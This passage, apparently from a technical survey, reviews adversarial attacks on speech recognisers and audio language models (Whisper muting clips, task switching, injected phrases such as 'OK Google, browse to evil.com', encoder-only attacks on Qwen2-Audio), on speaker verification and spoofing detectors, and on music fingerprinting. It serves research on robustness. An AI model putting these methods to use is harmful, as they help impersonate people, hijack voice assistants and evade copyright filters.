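Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, attacked all five sizes with white-box access. Their untargeted attack took 200 gradient steps on each of 75 recordings. Their targeted attack took up to 2,000 steps on each of 17 recordings, with "OK Google, browse to evil.com" as the target transcript. The table gives word error rates for the multilingual versions and, for comparison, a SpeechBrain recogniser trained on much less speech. The white noise is as strong as the speech, and the untargeted perturbation has an SNR of 40 dB.

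| Model | Clean | White noise, 0 dB | Untargeted attack, 40 dB | Chosen sentence produced | Mean SNR of targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 100% | 37 dB |
| Whisper tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 82% | 36.6 dB |
| Whisper base | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% | 77% | 35.1 dB |
| Whisper small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 53% | 32.0 dB |
| Whisper medium | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 65% | 29.5 dB |
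| Whisper large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 82% | 26.6 dB |

Olivier and Raj report that the error rate rises by 35 to 89 percentage points at 40 dB, although the error rates they list give a range of 32 to 90. They report that the targeted attack succeeded on 50% to 90% of sentences. It succeeded more often on the English-only versions, at 76% to 100%, with SNRs of 39 to 41 dB. With 17 recordings, each success changes the rate by about six points, so small differences between models mean little. Olivier and Raj also say they counted only attacks above 30 dB, but the averages for medium and large are below that, so they can't have applied the rule to every result.

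Carlini and Wagner's method initially worked poorly on Whisper because the first token was hard to change, so Olivier and Raj doubled that token's weight in the loss. Later tokens are probably easier to change because the decoder can use the preceding words as well as the audio, whereas it has only the audio for the first token.

### Noise tolerance and computed noise

Whisper small and the SpeechBrain recogniser are similar in size and accuracy on clean speech. White noise causes fewer errors in Whisper small (52% against 89%), but the computed perturbation affects both about equally. Training on varied recordings therefore made Whisper more tolerant of ordinary noise without making it more resistant to the attack.

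The geometry of the two kinds of noise helps explain the difference. A ten-second recording has 160,000 samples, and a random direction in that space typically has a cosine of about 1/400 with the gradient. White noise at 0 dB has 100 times the amplitude of a perturbation at 40 dB, yet it moves the recording only a quarter as far along the gradient as a perturbation aligned with it. Training on noisy speech makes a network more robust to typical noise. Such noise almost never points along the network's gradient, so the training does little to make the network less sensitive in that direction.

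Within the Whisper family, however, models that are more robust to white noise are also more robust to attack. From tiny to large, the error rate falls from 93% to 33% under white noise and from 96% to 34% under attack. Part of the drop under attack may be due to the attack's length, since 200 steps may not be enough for the largest models.

Noise tolerance can also help indirectly, by making added noise a more practical defence. Olivier and Raj added random noise to recordings before Whisper base transcribed them. This cut the error rate under the 40 dB attack from 80.4% to 21.4%, but raised the error rate on clean speech from 3.4% to 9.6%.

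### Confusing the language detector

Whisper's language detector outputs a single label, so an attack on it resembles one on a keyword recogniser. Olivier and Raj used 30 gradient steps, at an SNR of 45 dB, to make Whisper medium detect English, Tagalog or Serbian in recordings of seven languages. They targeted only the language label, but a wrong label was often enough to ruin the transcript. For Armenian and Lithuanian, which made up little of Whisper's training data, the word error rate rose above 100%, and the output was mostly a meaningless mix of the real and false languages. For English and Italian, two of the best-represented languages, the attack raised the word error rate by 16 to 60 percentage points when the false language differed from the real one.

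A universal 30-second perturbation was computed on 70 sentences to make the model identify speech in any language as Serbian. It raised the error rate by 20 to 40 percentage points at an SNR of nearly 40 dB.

### Silencing Whisper with a short clip

A transcript ends when the decoder outputs the end token, and Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, looked for a sound that triggers this token at once. They put a short clip a in front of the speech and left the speech itself unchanged. They computed it as a universal clip, from many recordings xⱼ:

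maximise Σⱼ log P(y₁ = end token | a followed by xⱼ), subject to ‖a‖∞ ≤ 0.02

Raina and colleagues computed one adversarial audio clip for each of eight Whisper models, from tiny to medium in English-only and multilingual versions. Each clip lasts 0.64 seconds (10,240 samples), and no sample exceeds 2% of full scale. On new recordings from the collection used to compute them, the clips produced an empty transcript between 97.8% and 99.7% of the time. Random clips had no such effect. On three other collections, the success rate stayed above 92%. The researchers ran no listening test but expect the clips to sound like static.

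Ending Whisper's transcript is an easy goal because the attacker has to make the end token the most likely output only once. The decoder then stops, and the rest of the recording is not transcribed. To make DeepSpeech output no words, an attacker has to make the blank or the space the most likely output in every frame.

The clips failed mostly on long recordings. With Whisper medium, the recordings on which the clip failed averaged 43 words, compared with 17 for the others, and the clip still cut their transcripts to an average of 25 words. Raina and colleagues also measured how strongly the first token's probability responded to small changes in the clip and in the speech. On Whisper medium, this gradient was 3,371 for the clip and 143 for the speech when the attack worked. When it failed, the figures were 314 and 803, so the speech still had more influence than the clip over the first token.

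The attack was less effective on the larger models when the task changed. Clips computed for transcription still silenced at least 94% of recordings when Whisper tiny was translating, but only 11% to 51% when Whisper medium was translating.

### No transfer between model sizes

Clips computed for Whisper tiny never silenced base, small or medium, and clips computed for medium never silenced tiny, base or small. Raina and colleagues think this is because the end token, unlike a word such as "zoo", has no sound of its own, so each model can link it to a different sound.

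They tested the idea by comparing the end token's internal representation with those of ordinary words and measuring how much this relationship changed between models. If the change was within the usual range for ordinary words, a shared clip should be possible. Four of the six pairs of multilingual models met this criterion, but the clips didn't transfer between the models in any of those pairs, so the explanation is incomplete at best.

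An attacker can sometimes make one clip work against two models by computing it on both. A clip computed on the English-only tiny, base and small models silenced tiny and base more than 98% of the time, but never silenced small.

### Partial suppression

Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, tested whether the clip could be quieter and shorter, using the English-only tiny and small models and recordings of TED talks. At a quarter of the original amplitude limit, a 0.64-second clip still silenced 100% of recordings on tiny and 98% on small. At an eighth of the limit, the rates fell to 74% and 9%. Shortened to 0.4 seconds, the quarter-limit clip silenced 80% on tiny and 95% on small. The clip generally worked best at the very start of the recording.

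They then relaxed the goal from an empty transcript to an early end. Their partial-suppression loss rewards the end token at any of the first few positions:

maximise the average over t = 1, …, T of log P(yₜ = end token | a followed by x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

On the tiny model, this raised the share of empty transcripts from 80% to 98% and cut the average length from 22 words to 2. On the small model, the share fell from 95% to 23%, but Wong and Shen say the search hadn't converged. They conclude that partial suppression allows even quieter clips, because an attack on tiny at a sixteenth of the original limit reached a word error rate of 97%. But those transcripts were nearly full length, and another measure of similarity to the correct text had changed little. A few very long, wrong transcripts may have inflated the average error rate.

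Neither kind of clip transferred between the two models. A filter that removed frequencies above 6,500 to 7,000 Hz reduced complete suppression on the tiny model from 100% to about 36%, though the researchers didn't test an attacker who had prepared for the filter.

### Switching the task

Raina and Gales (2024), in *Controlling Whisper*, computed clips that make Whisper medium translate speech into English when the user has set it to transcribe. The loss rewards the text that Whisper itself would write in translation mode. With French speech, the share of English output depended on the strength of the clip:

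| Length | Amplitude limit | English output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 s | 0.02 | 43% |
| 0.64 s | 0.2 | 62% |
| 5.12 s | 2.0 | 98% |

Audio samples lie between −1 and 1, so the last limit lets the clip be as loud as the format allows. This goal therefore takes much more sound than silencing the model.

Whisper wrote its output for each recording either entirely in English or entirely in French, and a stronger clip only increased the number of recordings that switched. This is probably because once the decoder has written a few words of English, the most likely continuation is more English, so the clip only has to influence the start.

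When the switch worked on French, the translations were about as good as in the normal translation mode. For German, Russian and Korean, over 95% of the output was English, but the quality was lower. With Russian, 167 translations began with "however, it is clear", compared with one when the clip was absent. Whisper seems to have started transcribing the clip itself as words.

### What the decoder expects next

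The decoder's reliance on earlier tokens also helps attackers who want to replace a whole transcript. *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) computed clips of about one second for 13 recognisers. In one attack, the transcript has to begin with "Give me a wrong answer" and continue with the speaker's real words. In another, it has to consist only of "OK Google, browse to evil.com". The table shows the success rates when the recogniser receives the clip and the speech as a file. The third column is the word error rate for the speaker's own words after the added phrase.

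| Recogniser | Phrase added | Errors in the rest | Transcript replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, three versions | 94–99.9% | 1–4% | – |
| Omnilingual ASR, two CTC versions | 99.6–99.8% | 2–4% | – |
| Omnilingual ASR, two language-model versions | 99.9–100% | 2% | 91–92% |
| Whisper, tiny to medium | 92–99.7% | 10–16% | 95–99.6% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 93% | 19% | 84% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 98% | 21% | 96% |

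The recognisers in the first two rows use CTC, the frame-by-frame method of DeepSpeech. Liu and colleagues give no results for replacing the transcripts of these recognisers. A CTC recogniser has no end token, so a clip at the start can't easily stop it from transcribing the speech that follows. In Whisper and the language-model versions of Omnilingual ASR, a multilingual recogniser from Meta, the clip can make the recogniser output the chosen sentence and then the end token. The attacker has to force more tokens than when silencing the recogniser, but the success rates are nearly as high.

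Adding a phrase is less surprising, because anyone who said "give me a wrong answer" before the speaker began would get the same transcript. The attack matters only if people don't hear the phrase in the clip, so for tests with loudspeakers, Liu and colleagues shaped the clips to resemble a phone notification or a car horn. On average, these clips added a phrase 91.5% of the time and replaced the transcript 89.5% of the time.

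Liu and colleagues argue that the decoder's expectations carry the influence of the clip forward. If so, likely sentences should be easier targets than unlikely ones. In the attacks on wav2vec 2.0 described in the previous section, adding a language model did help when the targets were ordinary English. But Liu and colleagues' file tests used only one sentence for each goal, so they couldn't compare likely and unlikely targets.

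### Forecasting speech that nobody has spoken yet

An attacker can also use a language model. The attack by Xie and colleagues on live speech transcribes the first one to four seconds and uses the language model Llama 3 8B to predict the next words. A generator network then uses the audio and the text to compute a perturbation for a three-second stretch of speech that it has not yet received. Any error counts as a success, so there is no target sentence.

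The strongest result, a word error rate of 35.6% on wav2vec 2.0, assumes that generating the perturbation takes no time. In practice, it takes about 0.6 seconds. The next table averages the error rates over the four listening times.

| Delay | With transcript and forecast | Same generator, sound only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 15.6% |
| 0.5 s | 19.2% | 17.1% |
| 1 s | 17.0% | 14.2% |

With a realistic delay, the text adds only two or three points. It is also unclear whether predicting the right words is what helps. When Xie and colleagues replaced the forecast with the recogniser's own transcript of the coming speech, the average error rate without delay was 17.9%, ten points lower than with the forecast. If the attack depended on knowing the coming words, it should have done better with the transcript. They conclude that the generator benefits from having text, whether or not the forecast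 is accurate.

The forecast attack also beat a gradient attack that had access to the whole recording, which suggests that the gradient attack was poorly optimised. Perturbations computed on the other recognisers changed Whisper small's error rate by no more than about 1.5 points from its normal 4%.

### Short clips against audio language models

An audio language model joins an audio encoder to a large language model, which takes a written instruction along with the sound. Qwen2-Audio, for example, combines the encoder of Whisper large-v3 with the 7-billion-parameter language model Qwen-7B. The user can ask it to transcribe, translate or describe a recording.

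*Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tests the muting attack on Qwen2-Audio and IBM's Granite-Speech. The table shows the share of empty answers with greedy decoding and with beam search.

| Clip length | Qwen2-Audio, greedy | Qwen2-Audio, beam | Granite-Speech, greedy | Granite-Speech, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 s | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
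| 1.6 s | 95.5% | 95.8% | 74.0% | 17.3% |
| 3.2 s | 100% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 46.0% |
| 6.4 s | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81.1% |

A clip of the length that silenced Whisper does not silence these models. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the models' larger size, but the models also differ from Whisper in design. Beam search partly protects Granite-Speech because its default setting favours longer texts, so an empty output can score lower than a longer one even when the end token is the most probable first token.

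The 3.2-second clip was computed with an instruction to transcribe, but it also silenced Qwen2-Audio on at least 97% of recordings from the same collection when the instruction was to translate or to identify the speaker's gender. Another clip made the model transcribe English speech when the user had asked for a French translation. These transcripts had a word error rate of 6.3%, close to the 5.2% the model achieved when asked for a transcript.

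Ma and colleagues also computed clips that work mainly on certain kinds of speech. One silenced 92% of recordings of women and 15% of recordings of men. Another silenced 85% of English recordings but no French ones. The effect of a fixed clip can therefore depend on the speech that follows it.

### Attacking only the encoder

All the clips for Qwen2-Audio required gradients from the whole model. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, used only the encoder. They had a speech synthesiser say the target phrase, and passed this recording x_target through the encoder E. They then searched for one universal perturbation δ that makes other recordings look like it:

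minimise the average over x of (1/L) Σₜ [1 − cos(Eₜ(x + δ), Eₜ(x_target))], subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 0.02

Here Eₜ is the encoder's output vector for frame t, and L is the number of frames. Each frame's vector has to point in the same direction as the vector for the matching target frame, so the perturbation has to match the whole phrase in order. The search does not use the language model. Unlike the short clips, δ overlaps the speech.

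Ziv and colleagues computed δ on audiobook recordings and tested it on 1,000 recordings from each of three other sets. They counted an attack as successful if Qwen2-Audio's transcript matched the target exactly, ignoring case, punctuation and spaces. For "Hey Qwen", they also accepted similar spellings such as "Quinn".

| Test recordings | "Hey Qwen" | "Unlock the door" | "I will delete your data" |
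|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 79.4% | 94.5% | 89.0% |
| Banking calls | 78.1% | 97.7% | 92.0% |
| One-second commands | 61.0% | 85.5% | 93.6% |
| Average | 72.8% | 92.6% | 91.5% |

Random noise with the same limit never produced a target. Ziv and colleagues suggest that one-second recordings leave too little room for the wake phrase, but the longest phrase did best on those recordings.

The results show that Qwen2-Audio recognises the phrase, but not that an assistant would carry out the command. Ziv and colleagues support their claim of minimal distortion only with spectrograms, and report no listening test or signal-to-noise ratio. Their search used about half the memory and a quarter of the time of a search through the whole model. They compared the two methods only on memory and time, so it isn't clear whether leaving out the language model lowers the success rate.

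An encoder-only attack matters most if many systems share an encoder. As with matching features at the front end, if the encoder's vectors for x + δ match those for the target phrase, any language model that reads them receives the same input for both. The match is only approximate, however, and another language model might respond differently to what remains of the original speech. Ziv and colleagues tested one model, so they haven't shown that a perturbation also works on a second system with the same encoder.

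For an attack to transfer, the models also have to share weights. The muting clips didn't transfer between Whisper's sizes, even though their designs are similar. A company that trains the encoder further ends up with weights that are neither the same as the original's nor unrelated to them. Nafez and colleagues found strong transfer between public recognisers and their further-trained versions, which suggests that such training may not be enough protection.

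### Recognisers in use in late 2026

Whisper is still common, but it now has many competitors. Hugging Face's *Open ASR Leaderboard* describes Whisper large-v3 as a strong multilingual baseline that supports 99 languages. Handy's *best model by language*, a comparison of recognisers, lists Whisper large-v3-turbo beside Qwen3-ASR, Cohere Transcribe and NVIDIA's Canary and Parakeet. *ASR*, a list of models by the Hugging Face user tomdot-dev, shows about a million downloads each for Cohere Transcribe and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 ASR.

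In October 2026, Liu and colleagues tested Whisper large-v3, Whisper large-v3-turbo and Omnilingual ASR. None of the attacks in this section targeted Canary, Parakeet, Qwen3-ASR, Cohere Transcribe or Nemotron 3.5.

The design of these recognisers suggests which attacks might apply. According to The Decoder's *Open ASR Leaderboard tests more than 60 speech recognition models for accuracy*, systems built on large language models are the most accurate for English, with NVIDIA's Canary Qwen 2.5B in first place at a word error rate of 5.63%. This model's decoder writes token by token, so a clip that triggers the end token is a plausible threat. CTC versions of Parakeet are much faster and have no end token. According to NVIDIA's *What is the single most accurate open-source speech recognition model available* (2026), Canary Qwen uses the FastConformer encoder, so a perturbation computed on Whisper's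 encoder might not work on it.

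## Speaker verification, spoofing detection and music identification as targets

A speaker verification system scores how well a recording matches a stored voice and accepts the speaker if the score is high enough. Music identification services and synthetic speech detectors also compare a score with a threshold, so an attacker only has to move one score across the threshold rather than change the words in a transcript.

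### One score and one threshold

With S(x) as the score of recording x and θ as the threshold, the decision is

accept x if S(x) ≥ θ, otherwise reject x

An attacker who wants the system to accept the recording can minimise

f(x + δ) = max(θ − S(x + δ), −κ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The loss is positive when the system rejects the recording, and κ is a safety margin like the one in Abdoli and colleagues' universal attack. Someone who uploads a song and wants to avoid a match has the opposite aim, so they replace θ − S with S − θ.

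*FraudWhistler* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes current speaker verification systems as a network that turns a recording into a vector, called a speaker embedding, and a function that scores how similar two embeddings are. If that function is the cosine, the score lies between −1 and 1. New users enrol by recording several samples, from which the system computes and stores a reference embedding.

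Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, the enrolled speaker's embedding is [0.6, 0.8] and the threshold is 0.7. An attacker's recording with the embedding [1, 0] scores 0.60, so the system rejects it. If a perturbation moves the embedding to [1, 0.2], the score rises to 0.75 and the system accepts it. With a margin of κ = 0.1, the attack would continue until the embedding reached about [1, 0.3], which scores 0.80.

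The false acceptance rate is the share of other people's recordings that the system accepts. Lowering the threshold raises this rate and reduces how much an attacker has to increase the score. At θ = 0.6, the attacker in the example would need no perturbation.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) counts every attack on speaker verification as targeted because verification has only two possible answers. In identification, an open-set system names the enrolled speaker with the highest score if that score reaches a threshold θ, and otherwise rejects the recording. A closed-set system has no threshold and always names an enrolled speaker, much as a keyword classifier always picks a word.

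### Finding a threshold that the system hides

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Real Bob?*, attacked speaker recognition without access to the model. Their attack, FAKEBOB, submits recordings and reads the scores and the decision, but the system doesn't reveal θ. To estimate the gradient, it adds small random noises uⱼ to the recording and observes how the loss changes:

∇f(x) ≈ (1/mσ) · Σⱼ f(x + σuⱼ) · uⱼ

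The attack uses m = 50 noises, 25 random ones and their negatives, with σ = 0.001. If adding a noise raises the loss and subtracting it lowers the loss, the pair moves the gradient estimate toward that noise. The attack then takes an ordinary sign-gradient step. Each step requires 50 queries.

FAKEBOB finds the threshold by approaching it from below:

1. Submit a recording that the system rejects. Its highest score is a first guess that must be too low.
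2. Raise the guess by a tenth of that score.
3. Perturb the recording until its score reaches the guess or the system accepts it.
4. If the system accepts it, take the score as the estimate. Otherwise, return to the second step.

For a true threshold of 1.45, the estimate was 1.47 after about ten minutes. In verification, the direction of the gradient doesn't depend on the threshold θ, so an attacker could instead keep raising the score until the system accepts the recording. The estimate is more useful for setting a margin, or in open-set identification, where the loss depends on whether the threshold or a rival speaker's score is higher.

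Chen and colleagues tested speaker verification and both closed-set and open-set identification on two older statistical systems, one based on i-vectors and the other on a Gaussian mixture model. They made about 100 recordings for each task and changed no sample by more than 0.002 of full scale. The attack succeeded 99% of the time in every case, at average SNRs of 29 to 32 dB. Open-set identification took an average of 4,300 queries on the i-vector system and 1,900 on the Gaussian mixture system. The attack on the i-vector system took about four times as many steps when the attacker and the target speaker were of different sexes.

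The thresholds on these systems were lenient, with false acceptance rates of 8% to 11%. Chen and colleagues report that stricter settings made little difference, and their test on the commercial service Talentedsoft supports this. That service accepted 0.15% of impostors, yet all 100 attacks on it succeeded, using at most 2,500 queries on average.

Hiding the scores made a much bigger difference. Microsoft Azure's identification service returned only a name and a coarse confidence level, so Chen and colleagues computed perturbations on their own mixture model and relied on them transferring to Azure. The success rate was 26% at an SNR of 6.8 dB and 34% at 2.2 dB, where the perturbation's amplitude is more than three quarters of the speech's. Azure's verification service rejected 190 of 200 recordings as "too noisy" and accepted one of the other ten. Chen and colleagues report a 10% success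 rate, which counts only those ten recordings. The rate over all 200 is 0.5%.

FAKEBOB also worked through a loudspeaker, although its success rate against the open-set i-vector system fell from 100% at one metre to 40% at four metres and 10% at eight. These perturbations were loud too. Listeners heard noise in 85% of the adversarial recordings that still worked after playback, compared with 11% of the originals.

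### Why rebuilt spectrograms give fakes away

A FAKEBOB recording still sounds like the attacker. This doesn't matter if only software checks the recording, but a bank employee reviewing a disputed transaction would hear that the voice isn't the customer's. In *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures*, Kassis and Hengartner (2021) therefore started from synthetic speech in the victim's voice. To fool the target system, the recording had to pass both a speaker check and a spoofing detector.

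Earlier attacks on spoofing detectors perturbed spectrograms and fed them directly to the detector. Kassis and Hengartner objected that a real attacker has to send sound, and that converting the spectrograms to sound would undo the attack. They argued that the conversion can put back the machine traces that the perturbation removed, because many speech synthesisers also build waveforms from spectrograms. Reusing the original phases doesn't avoid the problem, because they don't match the altered magnitudes, and no human voice produces that combination. Audio rebuilt from perturbed spectrograms had worked against speaker verification systems, for example in the experiments of Kreuk and colleagues, but those systems aren't trained to detect such traces.

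They tested this on three detectors that take log power spectra. The table shows how often each detector accepted a fake as human speech when the attacker had full access to the detector. The number ε is the largest change to any entry of the spectrogram.

| Detector | Unaltered fakes | ε = 1, table | ε = 1, rebuilt sound | ε = 10, table | ε = 10, rebuilt sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENet | 8.6% | 74.3% | 26.3% | 100% | 59.3% |
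| LCNN-full | 3.5% | 51.8% | 22.6% | 100% | 99.8% |
| LCNN-half | 4.8% | 99.6% | 49.0% | 100% | 50.0% |

Conversion usually cut the attack's success rate by at least half, but the 99.8% result shows that a strong perturbation can survive it. When the researchers tested the rebuilt sounds on detectors they had not attacked, at most 10.5% passed, compared with 4% to 8% of unaltered fakes. Those failures could come from the conversion or from poor transfer between detectors.

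The objection also applies to newer methods, such as the vocoder attack on speech recognisers described earlier. That attack produces natural-sounding speech, but a detector might have learned to recognise the vocoder's output.

### Passing two checks with one recording

Kassis and Hengartner moved the perturbation to the waveform by writing front ends that pass gradients back to the samples. They then compared three losses, each minimised with repeated sign-gradient steps on stand-in models:

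- The detector loss makes a stand-in detector take the recording for human speech.
- The speaker loss makes a stand-in speaker check match the recording to one genuine sample y of the victim's voice.
- The joint loss is a weighted sum of both, λ₁ · ℓ_speaker(x, y) + λ₂ · ℓ_detector(x).

The spoofing detectors took log power spectra as input and the speaker verification system took MFCCs, so an attacker can't simply add perturbations computed in the two sets of features. If both gradients are computed with respect to the same waveform samples, the attacker can add them directly.

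A perturbation that helps a recording pass the spoofing detector can hurt it in speaker verification, and vice versa. Suppose the detector requires a score of at least 0.5 and the speaker check requires at least 0.7, and a cloned recording scores 0.2 and 0.8. A perturbation that adds 0.4 to the detector score but takes 0.2 from the speaker score gives 0.6 and 0.6, so the recording fails the speaker check. One that adds 0.35 and takes 0.05 gives 0.55 and 0.75, so the recording passes both.

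The experiment used 20,000 fake recordings from the ASVspoof 2019 collection. The stand-in and target detectors had different architectures and were trained on different speakers. The speaker check by itself accepted 72% of the unaltered fakes, but few passed both checks. The next table gives the best success rate for each loss across four perturbation limits and the available stand-ins.

| Detector in the target system | Unaltered fakes | Detector loss | Speaker loss | Joint loss |
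|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN-full | 1.5% | 22.7% | 11.6% | 34.1% |
| LCNN-half | 3.9% | 52.2% | 36.1% | 73.5% |
| SENet | 3.6% | 66.6% | 93.6% | 91.5% |

If a perturbation had no effect on the speaker check, at most 72% of the recordings could pass both checks. With the detector loss, the share passing both is below 72% in all three rows. With the joint loss, it is above 72% on two of the systems, so the joint loss must also have made some recordings match the victim's voice better.

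Although it uses no detector, the speaker loss did best on SENet. Kassis and Hengartner think that pulling a fake towards a genuine recording also removes machine traces. That may be true of the traces SENet relies on, but the loss achieved little against LCNN-full.

These results are best cases, and an attacker who can't test recordings on the target wouldn't know which settings to choose. Against LCNN-full, the joint attack's success rate fell from 34.1% at a perturbation limit of 0.001 to 4.6% at 0.007. With full access, the attacks succeeded almost every time at all four limits. The larger perturbations probably fitted the stand-in models too closely.

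Kassis and Hengartner also sent recordings over the internet with the Opus codec and 2% packet loss, to imitate a phone call. At the largest limit, 10% to 37% of the recordings passed both checks, depending on the models, compared with 2% to 8% of unaltered fakes. In a listening test like the one Kreuk and colleagues ran, people were right 54% of the time, close to chance. The listeners compared two synthetic versions, so the test shows that the perturbation was hard to hear but doesn't show whether the clone sounded human.

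### Spoofing detectors since 2023

Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, treat perturbed synthetic speech as a separate class, which they call adversarial spoofing. The ASVspoof competitions, which supply much of the data for training detectors, first included adversarial attacks in the edition that Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) describe in *ASVspoof 5*. That edition also included metrics for detectors that work together with speaker verification. The attacks badly weakened the reference detectors, but the entrants' systems did substantially better.

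Detectors can also miss fake speech that hasn't been perturbed. According to *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), the best systems of 2019 made almost no errors on that year's 19 kinds of fake but did poorly on others, because detectors learn cues specific to their training data. *FoeGlass* (2026) exploits this weakness by generating new synthetic speech that a detector misses, without adding perturbations. Generated speech that fooled one detector usually fooled others more often than ordinary synthetic speech did.

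Some attacks filter the recording instead of adding noise. *Malafide* (Panariello, Ge and colleagues, 2023) computes one short filter for each speech synthesis or voice conversion method, which works on recordings of any content and length. These filters made spoofing detectors perform about ten times worse, even when the attacker had no access to the detector. *Malacopula* (2024) applies the idea to speaker verification, using a nonlinear filter tuned to both the synthesis method and the speaker being impersonated.

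Panariello and colleagues found that systems resisted attacks better when their detector used self-supervised features. In *Escaping the Linearity Trap*, Liao, Liu and colleagues (2026) suspect that weak attacks make such detectors look more robust than they are. They studied detectors of synthetic singing built by fine-tuning a self-supervised speech network on real and fake songs. They think ordinary attacks follow the direction to which fine-tuning made the attacker's stand-in detector most sensitive, and that other detectors can resist a change in that direction.

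Their attack compares the network before and after the further training. Let B(x) be the original network's output and D(x) the stand-in detector's output, both scaled to length one. The attack minimises

−κ₀ · B(x + δ) · B(x) + κ₁ · D(x + δ) · D(x)

The first term keeps the song the same for the general speech network, and the second makes it look different to the detector. An inner stage of the search pushes the perturbation off the direct path before this loss guides it. Liao and colleagues report an average success rate on unknown detectors more than 13% above that of the best earlier attacks. This supports their suspicion for singing, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result because they didn't test the filters of Panariello and colleagues on speech.

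It remains unclear whether spectrogram or raw-waveform detectors are easier to fool. *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (Uddin, Farooq and Malik, 2025) compared six detectors of each kind on five collections. Like the WaveGuard tests, it used AUC, which here measures how often a detector ranks a genuine recording above a fake. Under an iterated gradient attack, the average AUC of the raw-waveform detectors fell from 0.75 to 0.09, so they nearly always ranked the fake as more genuine. The average for the spectrogram detectors fell from 0.86 to 0.35.

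The spectrogram figures aren't reliable enough for a ranking. On one collection, each spectrogram detector has identical results under four different attacks, and one detector's AUCs always equal the average of the other five. Simple changes also made detection much worse. Random noise lowered the average AUC of the raw-waveform detectors to 0.52, about the level of guessing.

### Removing a song's fingerprint

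Music identification systems count the matches between a recording and a song in a database, and an attacker who wants to avoid recognition has to lower that count. *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems* (Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) studies services that check uploads for copyrighted music. Most of these services keep their methods secret, so the paper works from a published method used by the song-recognition app Shazam.

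That method stores only the peaks of the spectrogram, the points louder than everything around them. Peaks survive noise well and take up little space. For example, suppose a peak is a value that is the largest within two places on either side. In the row of magnitudes [2, 5, 3, 1, 1, 4, 2], the peaks are the 5 and the 4, so the fingerprint is [0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0].

Saadatpanah and colleagues rebuilt this procedure as a small neural network with no trainable parameters. One layer smooths the waveform, another computes the magnitudes φ, and a third finds the largest magnitude in each neighbourhood. A point is a peak if its magnitude equals that maximum.

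An attacker could then simply reduce the number of shared peaks, but this produces fragile results. If the row above changes to [2, 4.9, 5.1, 1, 1, 4, 2], the first peak moves one place and no longer matches, yet another service might tolerate such a small shift. The researchers therefore used a loss that drives peaks out of a whole neighbourhood. For each peak i of the original song, it adds

max(0, c − (max over |j| ≤ w₁ of φ(i + j) − max over |j| ≤ w₂ of φ(i + j)))

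Here φ is computed from the altered song, w₁ is a wide radius and w₂ is a narrow one. The term reaches zero only when some point between the two radii is louder, by at least c, than every point within the narrow radius of the old peak. With w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, the largest value near the old first peak of the altered row is 5.1 at both radii, so the small shift does not reduce the term. The attack replaces each maximum with a smooth approximation so that the gradient reaches more than one point. A "remix" version also adds peaks from another song, which makes the change sound more natural.

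The researchers perturbed 30-second excerpts of popular songs and uploaded them to two services. The table gives the largest change to any sample, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Service | Songs that escaped | Computed perturbation | Random noise with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioTag | 90% | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| YouTube's Content ID | 67% | 0.10 | 0.32 |

If silence is at 0.5, these perturbations peak at 6% and 20% of the maximum amplitude. People could hardly notice the perturbations that fooled AudioTag, but those needed for YouTube were quite obvious, although the songs remained recognisable. Unlike many transfer studies, this one also tested random noise, which had to be 10 to 12 dB louder than the computed perturbations to fool the services. This shows that the computed perturbations did transfer. The results describe the services as they were in 2020.

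Saadatpanah and colleagues argue that copyright detection is vulnerable to adversarial attacks partly because an uploaded file never passes through a loudspeaker or microphone, so room conditions cannot degrade the perturbation. Different songs can also have very similar features, which makes protected music hard to separate from unprotected music.

Their remaining reason is that operators must keep false alarms rare. Most uploads match nothing in the database, and a false match can block a legitimate upload. If 100 of 10,000 uploads contain protected music, a false alarm rate of 1% flags 99 legitimate uploads, about as many as there are real matches. The operator therefore has to require strong evidence before declaring a match, so a perturbation doesn't have to remove as much evidence to prevent one.

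### Comparing how exposed the tasks are

The table sets these tasks beside keyword spotting and transcription.

| Task | Attacker's goal | Outputs to control | Channel | Access to scores | Who may listen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker verification | raise a score | one | app, phone or microphone | some services | staff, who hear the wrong voice |
| Spoofing detection with a speaker check | raise two scores | two | app or phone | usually none | staff, who expect the victim's voice |
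| Music identification | lower a match count | one | uploaded file | usually none | an audience that knows the song |
| Keyword spotting | raise one word above the rest | one | microphone | usually none | people nearby |
| Transcription of a chosen sentence | produce every word | dozens | file or microphone | usually text only | people nearby |

A single output doesn't make a task easy to attack in practice. FAKEBOB succeeded with a quiet perturbation when it had access to the scores, but without them it had limited success even with a loud one. The difficulty of an attack also depends on which errors the system's operator most wants to avoid. A bank worried about impostors raises the threshold for speaker verification, which makes attacks harder. A spoofing detector that must not reject real customers, or a copyright filter that must not block original music, has to be more lenient and is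 therefore easier to attack.

Lan and colleagues rank the channels from easiest to hardest: direct files, sound played through the air, and phone calls, which they assume involve both the air and the network. Kassis and Hengartner's phone experiment was easier than such a call because they fed the recording in digitally instead of playing it through the air.

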